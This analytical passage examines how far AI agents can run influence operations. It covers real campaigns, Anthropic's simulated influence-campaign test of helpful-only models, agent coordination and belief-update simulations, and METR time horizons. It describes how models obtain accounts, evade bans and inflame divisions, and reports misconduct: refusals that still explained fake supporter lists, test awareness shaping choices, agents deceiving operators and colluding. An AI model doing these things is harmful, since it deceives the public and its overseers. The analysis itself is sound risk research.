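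According to The Jerusalem Post, US officials told the Times that this was one of the first cases of agents built on Chinese models handling every stage of an influence campaign. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), which carries a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, makes the slightly weaker claim that agents played a part in "nearly the entire process". It also reports the assessment that the campaigns were relatively crude but mattered because freely available models had automated work that used to need many people.

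"Every stage" may cover less than it seems to. The two summaries mention stages from opening accounts to posting and coordinating messages, but neither mentions an agent that chose the audience, measured the results or changed the plan.

The best evidence that agents controlled accounts comes from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. IntelEye used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts that posted about Israel's upcoming elections. Co-founder Maor Sellek confirmed on the record that the company had handed accounts over to autonomous agents. He described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, and denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns.

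IntelEye has an obvious interest in calling this an experiment. Its agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which is consistent with a test but also with an operation meant only to inflame an argument. In either case, agents did not do everything, according to Sellek. The company bought its 10,000 accounts, and only about 1,000 worked. The shortage of usable accounts probably limited the project more than any shortage of agents. Sellek also said the agents had little success when they commented on posts to raise engagement.

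IntelEye's 1,000 accounts and the Israeli network that Meta removed, which had 1,259 accounts on Facebook and Instagram, should count as separate operations unless better evidence links them. Meta doesn't name a company, and Israel isn't among the countries it lists as targets.

### Two accounts of an Iranian network

The Iranian campaign is easier to match to a public report. Meta reported in August that it had removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that originated in Iran and targeted the United States. The accounts posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme pages, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted against the Republican Party. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

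The Express Tribune describes an Iranian campaign active in the first half of 2026. Its accounts, which had nearly 80,000 followers, posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and criticized Republicans. These are almost certainly the same accounts.

Meta and the Times agree on where the network came from, whom it targeted, how it behaved and how many followers it had. They differ on what AI did. Meta says only that AI generated some of the content, which it says "operators" produced and spread, and doesn't mention agents. The claim that agents opened the accounts and ran them with little human involvement rests mainly on unnamed US officials cited by the Times. *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, the Axios article that first reported the story, judged the tactics not especially novel.

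Meta's silence doesn't refute the officials, since a meme posted by an agent can look the same as one posted by a person. Intelligence agencies may also have had access to the operators' own systems. But the officials were describing several campaigns at once, and their claims may fit the Chinese campaign better than the Iranian one. The network's size isn't evidence either way, because a few people could run 35 accounts by hand.

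The operators also sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets proposing joint posts. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of them agreed. If agents wrote the messages, they failed at one of the harder tasks in an influence operation, getting real people who have reason to be careful to cooperate. If people wrote them, the campaign was less automated than the officials suggested.

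Neither source shows who set the targets or changed the plan. The network may have attacked Republicans because someone in Iran wrote that into the first instruction, a manager asked for it every week, or the agents noticed that such memes did well. The accounts would look similar in all three cases. To place the campaign at level 4, we would need the agents' instructions and a record of when people stepped in, and no one has published either.

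### Which stages software took over

The table sorts the cases by who did most of the work at each stage. "Automated" means that a model or other software did the work, even if a person set up the software. Writing is at least partly automated in every case, and posting in about half. No case shows software choosing the goal or changing the plan. This may reflect limits on what investigators can see as well as what agents did.

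| Case | Goals and targets | Obtaining accounts | Writing | Posting and replying | Changing the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence service, 2025 | People | Unknown | Automated | Automated | Unknown |
| Kenyan tweets | People | Unknown | Automated | Probably people | Unknown |
| Russian state-media desks | People | Existing outlets | Partly automated | People | Unknown |
| Bangladeshi fake news | People | Unknown | Automated | Posting automated, replies unknown | Unknown |
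| French agency's news sites | People | Unknown | Automated | Automated on the sites, unknown on X | Unknown |
| Malaysian election platform | People | Unknown | Automated | Automated | People, at least in part |
| MEK-linked shared agent | People | Unknown | Automated, with human approval | Partly automated | People, at least in part |
| UAE-linked "Deadshot" | People | Unknown | Automated | Unknown | Unknown |
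| Iranian propaganda institutions | People, with plans drafted by Claude | Unknown | Automated | Largely people | Unknown |
| Central African radio station | People | Existing outlets | Partly automated | People | People, at least in part |
| Israeli network removed by Meta | Probably people | Unknown | Comments automated, posts unknown | Comments automated, posts unknown | Unknown |
| IntelEye | Unknown | People | Automated | Automated | Unknown |
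| Iranian meme network, according to Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Partly automated | Unknown | Unknown |
| Iranian and Chinese campaigns, according to US officials | Unknown | Automated | Automated | Automated | Unknown |

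## Whole campaigns run by models in simulation

The main public evidence for level 4, a whole campaign over weeks with little human direction, comes from simulations. In September 2026, a helpful-only version of Claude scored within a few points of the maximum on Anthropic's test, although none of its campaigns reached a real person.

### How Anthropic's test works

Anthropic first ran its test in April 2026 and rebuilt it in July. It uses a helpful-only version of each model. As Anthropic describes it in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a run now goes roughly like this:

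1. Anthropic gives the model an assignment and a harness connected to several simulated social media platforms.
2. The model obtains accounts, for which it also has to find phone numbers and email addresses.
3. It publishes posts as a set of personas, reads the replies and tracks the campaign's metrics.
4. The simulated platforms ban some accounts and limit how much others can do, and the model has to keep the campaign going anyway.
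5. In some runs, the operator changes the campaign's objective partway through.
6. Anthropic scores the campaign against a rubric worth 32 points.

Anthropic tests each model in two scenarios. In "voter suppression", the model runs a fake grassroots campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In "domestic polarization", it looks for divisions between demographic groups and tries to inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group's culture. Each scenario has three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of personas, the set of platforms and the length of the campaign. Anthropic runs each combination of scenario and difficulty eight times, for a total of 48 campaigns per model, and publishes the median score at the highest difficulty.

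The campaigns last several weeks, almost certainly of simulated time. Anthropic sets the length as part of the difficulty level. It also tested the final version of Mythos 5.1 before release, which would have been hard to schedule if each campaign had taken weeks of real time. The company doesn't report how long a run takes or how many actions it contains.

Success in a simulation lasting several weeks is therefore limited evidence of what a model can do over real weeks. Suppose a model completes a six-week simulated campaign in one afternoon, making a few dozen decisions per simulated week. It has put the steps in a sensible order and recovered from setbacks, which is a real achievement. But it hasn't kept hundreds of accounts working, or their stories consistent, through the thousands of small events that six real weeks might bring.

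The change of objective in step 5 is realistic because clients change their minds. It tests how well a model follows a new instruction, but not whether the model would notice on its own that the old objective no longer made sense.

### Scores from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.1

The table gives the median scores of the helpful-only models, out of 32.

| Model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
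| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored at least 5 points higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios. Anthropic had made the test harder in July, and by the start of September a model was already scoring near the top of the scale.

These may no longer be the highest scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded model on November 9. According to the contents list in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the upgraded model's system card also has a section on influence campaigns.

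The percentages from the April version are not comparable with the scores in the table. In that version, Anthropic set 70 success criteria for each scenario and reported the average share each model completed. Mythos Preview completed 59.5% in voter suppression and 42.1% in polarization. Opus 4.6 completed 54.4% and 33.7%, and Sonnet 4.6 completed 41.8% and 34.0%. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported that only Mythos Preview and the newer Opus 4.7 had completed more than half the tasks. That probably refers to the average of the two scenarios, since Opus 4.6 passed 50% in voter suppression.

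Mythos 5.1's 29.5 points, or 92%, can't be compared directly with the 60% from five months earlier because Anthropic changed the test in July. It strengthened the simulated defenses, made accounts harder to obtain, rewrote the rubric and raised the number of runs from three to eight. The tasks became harder, but the new rubric could be either stricter or more generous than the old one.

Anthropic's written assessments are a better guide to the trend. In April, it judged that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for "most operational steps" and couldn't manage personas and networks effectively by itself. Outside evaluators got similar results. In July, it judged that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for "many operational steps". In September, it wrote that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 "demonstrates operational capability in running influence campaigns", and its discussion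 of the results no longer mentioned a need for substantial human direction.

### What a gap of a few points can show

The verdicts on Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ much more than some of their scores. In the polarization scenario, Opus 5 scored 26.0 out of 32 and Mythos 5.1 scored 28.5. Yet Anthropic judged Opus 5 "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation", while Mythos 5.1 fell in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, its level for running deceptive operations end-to-end with less than 10% human oversight.

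Anthropic hasn't published the score at which that range begins. If the verdicts depended only on the scores and both scenarios had the same cutoff, the cutoff would be above 26.0 and no higher than 28.5. The company may also have read the logs and seen a qualitative difference that the scores don't reflect, but it doesn't describe one.

The 2.5-point gap could be luck, depending on how much a model's score varies from run to run, which Anthropic doesn't report either. If the standard deviation were 3 points, the median of eight runs would vary by a little over 1 point by chance, and the gap between two models' medians by nearly 2. A 2.5-point gap could then easily be luck, but the 6-point gap between the same two models in voter suppression almost certainly wouldn't be. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, even the 2.5-point gap would be very unlikely to be luck.

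Mythos 5.1 came first in both scenarios, so it is probably better at this test than the earlier models. It is harder to tell how much better it would be at running a campaign, because points on a rubric may not matter equally. For example, a model could lose a point for repetitive posts, which might do a campaign little harm, or for a mistake that exposed the whole network, which could end the campaign.

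The scores also don't measure human oversight, so the share of points Mythos 5.1 missed, about 8% in one scenario and 11% in the other, can't be compared with the 10% in the definition of Tier 2. A person might be able to supply the missing 8% with a single decision, or might have to watch the campaign all day to catch the one moment when the model goes wrong. Anthropic could measure oversight by letting a person step in whenever a campaign was failing and recording how often that happened and what the person decided.

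### The case for treating Tier 2 as reached

Anthropic's first reason for calling the Tier 2 result "inconclusive" is that Mythos 5.1 scored at or near the maximum the test could measure. This is a weak reason, because a student who gets 29.5 out of 32 on an exam may know far more than the exam covers. The test may have been too easy for a high score to mean much, but the model may also be more capable than the test could measure.

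Anthropic has handled a similar uncertainty about chemical and biological weapons differently. Its lower tier for these weapons covers models that could significantly help people who have basic technical training. The company admits that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold, and it has "conservatively treated" several models as though they did, applying the corresponding safeguards. It could likewise treat Mythos 5.1 as a Tier 2 model until a better test showed otherwise.

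The use of simulated targets is a much stronger reason for caution, because a model could run every account flawlessly and still fail the psychological part of Tier 2. The closest test on people, which involved eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income, found only a tiny effect.

"Inconclusive" is a fair description of the evidence for Tier 2 as a whole, but separate verdicts on its two requirements would be more informative. Mythos 5.1 appears to have met most of the operational requirement in simulation, and nobody has properly tested the psychological one. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a more realistic test.

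### Refusals by the ordinary models

The fully trained models, which have been taught to refuse harmful requests, completed close to 0% of the campaign tasks in April, usually because they refused at the start. They refused again in July and September.

This is reassuring about someone who asks Claude outright to suppress votes, but less informative about the operators Anthropic caught using Claude in real operations, who mostly asked for one piece of work at a time. Anthropic separately tests for gradual misuse with a simulated user who leads the model toward election abuse over several turns. Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 90% of these conversations, with a margin of 5 points. In one, the user kept rewording a request for a list of invented supporters. The model declined each time, but its refusals described how someone could put such a list together.

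Refusals were also less consistent when the model controlled a computer. Anthropic gave it 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse, and it refused about 86% of the time, compared with about 94% for Opus 5. Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it applies in its products.

### Coordination among ten agents

In Anthropic's test, one model runs the whole campaign. An operator could instead give each account its own agent, and the agents would then have to coordinate. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would do this without a person directing them. The researchers, from the University of Southern California and two other universities, built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B.

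Ten of the agents were operators, who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at first. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these agreed with the campaign's politics and half opposed them. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran it three times under each of three conditions:

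- **Shared goal:** the operators had the same assignment but didn't know who their teammates were.
- **Known teammates:** each operator also had a list of the others.
- **Joint planning:** every five rounds, the operators also reviewed their results and each proposed three ideas. A separate agent then ranked the ideas and sent the top five back to everyone.

| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Joint planning |
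| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operators' re-shares that went to each other's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to each other's posts | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Overlap in what operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts that used the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

On several measures, operators that only knew who their teammates were coordinated about as closely as operators that planned together. Orlando and colleagues consider this one of their most interesting findings because it suggests that a network of agents may not need a central commander.

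The operators coordinated substantially even before they knew anything about each other. With just a shared goal, 82% of an operator's re-shares went to teammates, compared with about 18% if it had picked posts at random from the other 49 accounts. The operators probably found each other through the hashtag, since at first nobody else used it. The shared goal and the hashtag therefore seem to have produced most of the coordination, and the list of names added the rest.

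It is unclear how spontaneous this coordination was. Orlando and colleagues state in the main text that they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but their appendix describes the prompt for the known-teammates condition as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the rise from 82% to 96% is partly due to agents following instructions. According to the appendix, a random number generator also determined which kinds of action an agent took, while the model supplied the content, so the agents had less freedom than the word "autonomous" implies.

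The ordinary users re-shared the operators' posts more often when the operators were better organized, but they didn't comment more often, and the operators' audience didn't become more diverse. More than 80% of the users who already agreed with the campaign adopted the hashtag after seeing ten or fewer of the operators' posts, while opponents took longer. The paper acknowledges that using a hashtag isn't the same as supporting a candidate, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's opinion of the candidate changed.

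Some of the differences are also uncertain because each condition had only three runs. In the shared-goal condition, the share of original posts with the hashtag had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across runs, more than the 12-point difference between that condition and joint planning. All the agents used the same model and promoted a single slogan, so a network of different models with a more complicated message might coordinate less well.

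### IO Factory and beliefs that move by formula

IO Factory, the simulator that runs a campaign through ten phases, is far larger. In its main experiments, Olejnik and colleagues had 1,000 operator accounts try to influence 10,000 simulated civilians, using the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. They ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with a baseline that had the same civilians but no operators.

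Each civilian has a score from 0 to 10 for a given belief, such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian encounters a relevant post, a language model acting as a judge rates the post, and the software works out how far the belief moves:

change in belief = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition × update rate × direction × the judge's confidence

The judge supplies the persuasiveness, direction and confidence. The repetition factor makes the same post count for less each time a civilian sees it, down to a minimum. The update rate, which the researchers set in advance, determines how easily a particular belief changes.

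For example, suppose a post has a persuasiveness of 0.5, the judge's confidence is 0.8, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.6, the update rate is 0.1 and the remaining factors are 1. The civilian's belief moves by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024 points. If the researchers had chosen an update rate of 0.2, the same post would have moved it by 0.048 points. The size of the campaign's effect therefore depends directly on the update rate, which nobody has measured in people.

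One campaign tried to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects, which rose by 0.130 and 0.132 points compared with the baseline. The other campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336 points. All three shifts were statistically significant, so the operators reliably made a difference inside the simulation. These results don't show that a similar campaign would move real people by 1% to 3% of a scale, a reading that Olejnik and colleagues explicitly reject.

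The simulation is more useful for tracing how a result happened. The two beliefs in the first campaign moved by almost the same amount, but about 3% of the civilians' own posts were about trust in Russia and only 1% were about eating insects. Measuring the campaign by what people talked about would have led to a different conclusion than measuring their beliefs. On a real platform, researchers can usually see people's posts but not their beliefs.

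The largest run simulated 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators. Olejnik and colleagues used it only to show that the software works at that scale. Their evidence about changes in belief comes from the smaller runs, so the largest run doesn't show that 10,000 agents would be more persuasive than 1,000.

Compared with Anthropic's test, IO Factory is also weaker evidence that a model can run a campaign by itself. In IO Factory, the researchers chose which beliefs to target and which way to push them. The software controls when each phase begins, although the manager component can send the campaign back to an earlier one. In Anthropic's test, the model has to work out much more of the sequence itself.

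### What simulated targets leave out

Anthropic's simulation measures influence on Claude models playing social media users, the Southern California researchers count hashtags and re-shares by Llama agents, and IO Factory calculates influence with a formula. All three methods share several weaknesses as substitutes for a real audience.

Simulated people pay attention, so the simulations leave out most of the difficulty of reaching an audience. In the Southern California study, every agent received up to 100 recommended posts per round, and one account in five belonged to the campaign. In IO Factory, one account in 11 did, and about half of the civilians had some recorded interaction involving an operator. Real operations are tiny compared with the platforms they use, and their reach can be very uneven. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026)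 cites research finding that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation.

Simulated users may also hold on to new beliefs for too long. Most of the effect of a conversation on real people fades within months, but IO Factory's formula has no term for fading, so a belief stays the same until another post changes it. A model playing a social media user has the same problem unless its harness makes it lose interest or drift back to its old opinion. The longer a simulated campaign lasts, the more this could exaggerate its effect.

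Using Claude models on both sides could bias the results. The simulation would overstate the campaign's effect if one Claude model writes arguments that persuade another Claude model more than they would persuade people. It could also understate the effect if Claude is quicker than most people to recognize machine-written posts. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison with human readers, so we can't tell which bias is larger.

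The model running the campaign may also detect that it is in a simulation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 35% of the transcripts from its behavioral audit of Mythos 5.1, and in 43% for Mythos 5.2. That audit is separate from the influence campaign test, and the helpful-only versions may behave differently. But a model that recognizes a simulation could take risks it would avoid on a real platform, or put in less effort, and either would distort its score.

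Researchers could check some of this without running a covert campaign on anyone. The large persuasion experiments recorded how thousands of people's opinions changed after particular conversations. Researchers could give simulated versions of those people the same conversations, without revealing the results, and compare the changes. They could then ask the simulated people again after a simulated ten months. If the simulated people's opinions moved twice as far as the real people's, or never drifted back, we would know not to trust them as targets. A good match would be encouraging, but it would cover only single conversations with people who had agreed to take part. Olejnik and colleagues want their judge model checked in a similar way, against human ratings.

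### Forecasts of AI swarms

The best-known warning about campaigns run by agents is an article by Schroeder and colleagues, published in *Science* in January 2026. Its 22 authors include the journalist Maria Ressa and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The article defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate toward shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need minimal human oversight, and can work across platforms.

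The article says it distinguishes documented trends from projections. The documented trends include deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, fabricated news outlets, and laboratory experiments on persuasion. These are examples of AI-made content and persuasive models, and none meets the definition of a swarm. The article mostly uses "could" and "may" when it discusses swarms, and it calls the ways swarms might harm democracy "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and advertising markets work. It also mentions trends that might limit the damage, such as greater skepticism toward unverified content.

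The table compares the five features with the evidence since then.

| Feature | Closest evidence | Still a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting identities and memory | Real operators have given agents memory files | Thousands of personas that stay consistent for months |
| Coordination with varied tone and content | Ten simulated agents coordinated, but with very similar posts | Coordinated accounts that seem unrelated |
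| Adapting in real time | Mythos 5.1 scored highly in simulated campaigns with bans and rate limits | Millions of small experiments on real users |
| Minimal human oversight | Simulated campaigns, and officials' descriptions of real ones | A real campaign with a public record showing that agents made the decisions |
| Working across platforms | Simulated platforms, and officials' descriptions of real accounts | A swarm that adapts on several real platforms at once |

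Varied coordination is the feature the simulations support least. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade older detection systems because each account would write and behave differently. In the Southern California study, the operators' posts had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary users' posts, and closer coordination raised it to 0.91. The posts were this similar even though one agent suggested during a planning session that each member emphasize a different aspect of the message. An operator might get more variety by using several models or asking for it more firmly, but that experiment doesn't show that agents can coordinate closely and still write differently from one another.

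The forecast and the evidence from IO Factory aren't fully independent either, because three of the article's authors, including its lead author, also worked on the simulator. The simulator paper makes more cautious claims than the article about what simulations can establish. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that simulation may be "the only reliable window" into how swarms behave, because defenders can't see how real ones make decisions. They hoped it would also reveal the limits of the swarms' persuasive power. A simulation can show reasonably well how swarms behave if it runs the same models that real operators use, but it can't show how persuasive they are while the people being persuaded are models, or numbers updated by a formula.

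## Strategy over months without human direction

Nobody has publicly shown an agent pursuing a strategy for months without human direction (level 5) in an influence operation. Anthropic's simulated campaigns cover only several weeks. For anything longer, the best evidence comes from software tasks and agents that run small businesses.

### What strategic coherence would look like

We could reasonably call an agent strategically coherent if its log showed five things over several months:

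- **Keeping the goal:** after thousands of small tasks, its actions still serve the aim it started with.
- **Noticing failure:** it recognizes from the results that a plan isn't working, without anyone pointing this out.
- **Changing the plan for a good reason:** the evidence for a change comes before the change and supports it. An agent that switched audiences at random would also be changing its plan.
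- **Spending resources over time:** it still has money and working accounts when the most important events arrive.
- **Staying consistent across accounts:** its accounts keep serving one aim, without contradicting their own histories, even after the plan changes.

Suppose an agent has six months and $60,000 to turn a town against a planned stadium. In the fifth week, a small survey suggests that residents worry about traffic and hardly care about the cost, which has been the campaign's main theme. A coherent agent would switch to traffic and save most of the money for the weeks before the vote. Without that coherence, it might keep campaigning on cost, spend the whole budget in two months, or spend its time arguing with a single commenter.

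A memory file can handle the first item, as the doctrine file did for the "Deadshot" persona. It helps little with the other four, and a fixed file could make it harder for an agent to recognize that its plan is outdated.

### Doppelganger as a human benchmark

Doppelganger, a Russian covert campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, shows what human operators do over several months. Meta links it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company, and to ANO Dialog, an organization that the Moscow city government founded. By late 2024, the campaign mostly tried to run huge numbers of crude advertisements, each with a few words over an image, in Germany, France and Israel. In the first half of 2026, Meta saw it change course several times.

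| When | What changed | What an unattended agent would have had to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late January | Daily activity stopped for more than a month | Whether to stop, and when to start again |
| March | The ads returned, aimed at Hungary before its election | That Hungary now mattered more than the usual targets, and which party to attack |
| Late May | The ads went back to France and Germany, but not Israel | That the work in Hungary was over, and that Israel was no longer worth the effort |
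| During the half-year | Separate campaigns targeted Armenia, Moldova, the United States and other countries | How to divide money and staff, and which methods suited each audience |

The separate campaigns also worked differently from the original. One that targeted Armenia's June election set up local media brands and tried to reach Armenians in Germany, France and the United States. Another placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, on American news sites that publish for a fee. It advertised the articles and ran a survey on whether Americans viewed Dmitriev positively.

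An agent without human direction would have had to make all these choices from a single instruction, such as "weaken European support for Ukraine". Few of them look hard on their own. A model can easily find out that Hungary has an election coming, for example. It is harder to get the agent to revisit its plan, because an agent that routinely buys ads in France and Germany could continue indefinitely without reassessing whether to switch to Hungary.

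Meta reports what changed but not why. The pause in January might have resulted from a strategic rethink, a missed payment or a technical failure, and a client may have ordered the move to Hungary.

Doppelganger also sets a fairly low standard for long-term strategy. Meta's automated systems typically block its ads before anyone sees them, yet the operators came back in March with the same methods. They have kept going for years but seem bad at noticing failure, though they may be paid for volume rather than results. An agent could match this part of their record just by continuing to repeat the same methods.

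### What time horizons measure

METR's "time horizon" is the most widely used measure of how long a task AI agents can handle. It is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times paid professionals on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve relating task length to the model's success. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour.

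The 27 hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent can also work for a long time without doing a long task. METR would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split up the work. Most of the labor in an influence operation is like this, since 100,000 comments on unrelated posts are 100,000 short tasks. Managing a strategy, however, is a long task in METR's sense, like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

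METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and success criteria that software can check. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where mistakes are irreversible or success is hard to measure. But agents improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks.

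Agents do much less well on ordinary work than the 27-hour figure suggests. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system, setting its priorities and judging which results to pursue. In a November follow-up, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

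By METR's 50% standard, that is a time horizon of at most three hours, about a ninth of 27 hours. Some of the gap may come from tasks that were impossible as described. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found a shortfall on ordinary work. Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees.

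### Agents that run businesses

Business simulations test whether an agent stays coherent over many connected decisions. In the company Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a run covers many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a model's score is its average over five runs.

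Every model tested on the first version of Vending-Bench broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. According to The Decoder, an agent would typically misread its situation, for instance by believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then get stuck in a loop or abandon the task. This happened regardless of how much text the model could read at once, so a bigger memory would not have been enough to prevent it.

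More recent models can run the business for the full year. In a competitive version in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy in the version without competitors would earn about $63,000. Competition lowers what anyone can earn, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but surviving the year is clearly easier than running the business well.

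Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in company offices, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, and customers could send them requests on Slack, a workplace messaging service. When an agent asked for help, people restocked the machine for a fee. This arrangement involves human labor but hardly any human direction, because the agent gives the orders. An agent running an influence operation could similarly hire freelancers for work it couldn't do itself.

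The company has since moved on to cafés, stores and radio stations, which its co-founder Petersson describes in the talk *Vending-Bench* (2026). ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* (2026) lists recurring problems in the deployments: performance that degrades as the model's context fills up, poor social intelligence, and deceptive behavior in newer Claude models. Deception might help an influence operation, but an agent that also deceived its operator by overstating its results would hide the failures that most needed repair.

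### How errors accumulate

Long tasks are hard partly because small risks add up. Suppose a campaign depends on 100 decisions and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any error ruins the campaign, the chance of success is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

An agent that can repair its errors does much better:

chance of success = (1 − error rate × share of errors left unrepaired)ⁿ, where n is the number of decisions

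If the agent catches and fixes half its errors in time, only 0.5% of its decisions do lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 decisions | Success over 1,000 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can make ten times as many decisions as one that repairs none and still have the same 37% chance of success. This is one reason to expect large gains from better harnesses, since a harness that makes an agent check its work could increase repairs without changing the model.

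The 37% figure is too pessimistic, because most mistakes in a campaign aren't fatal. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If decisions in a campaign follow a similar pattern, an agent will keep getting certain kinds of decision wrong however often it tries.

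To correct an error, an agent must also detect it. A vending agent can count its stock to check whether an order has arrived, but an agent running an influence operation may have no equally simple way to check whether its message is working.

Operators might tolerate a high failure rate. If ten independent campaigns each had a 37% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. But campaigns that used the same model would probably share its weaknesses, and someone would still have to recognize which one had worked.

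### From 27 hours to three months

Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. Going from a 27-hour time horizon to a 500-hour one takes log₂(500 ÷ 27) = 4.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about 15 months, so models would get there around February 2028 if the trend held.

The answer depends heavily on the starting point and the speed.

| Assumption | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 500 hours |
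| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's November figures | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 15 months |
| True horizon 2.3 times longer | 62 hours | 3.6 months | 11 months |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter | 12 hours | 3.6 months | 19 months |
| Slower doubling, as in METR's original paper | 27 hours | 7 months | 29 months |
| Horizon on ordinary work, as at OpenAI | 3 hours | 3.6 months | 27 months |

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times were systematically wrong by about as much as individual people's times differ. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

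Forecasts of the trend have been hard to judge even within a year. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (plausible range 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the forecast was already much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although METR used different tasks to obtain it.

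Multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor isn't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily each time task length was multiplied by the same factor. The leading models passed 30 minutes long ago, so the easy stretch doesn't explain their recent progress. Nobody can check whether the pattern holds at 500 hours without tasks of that length.

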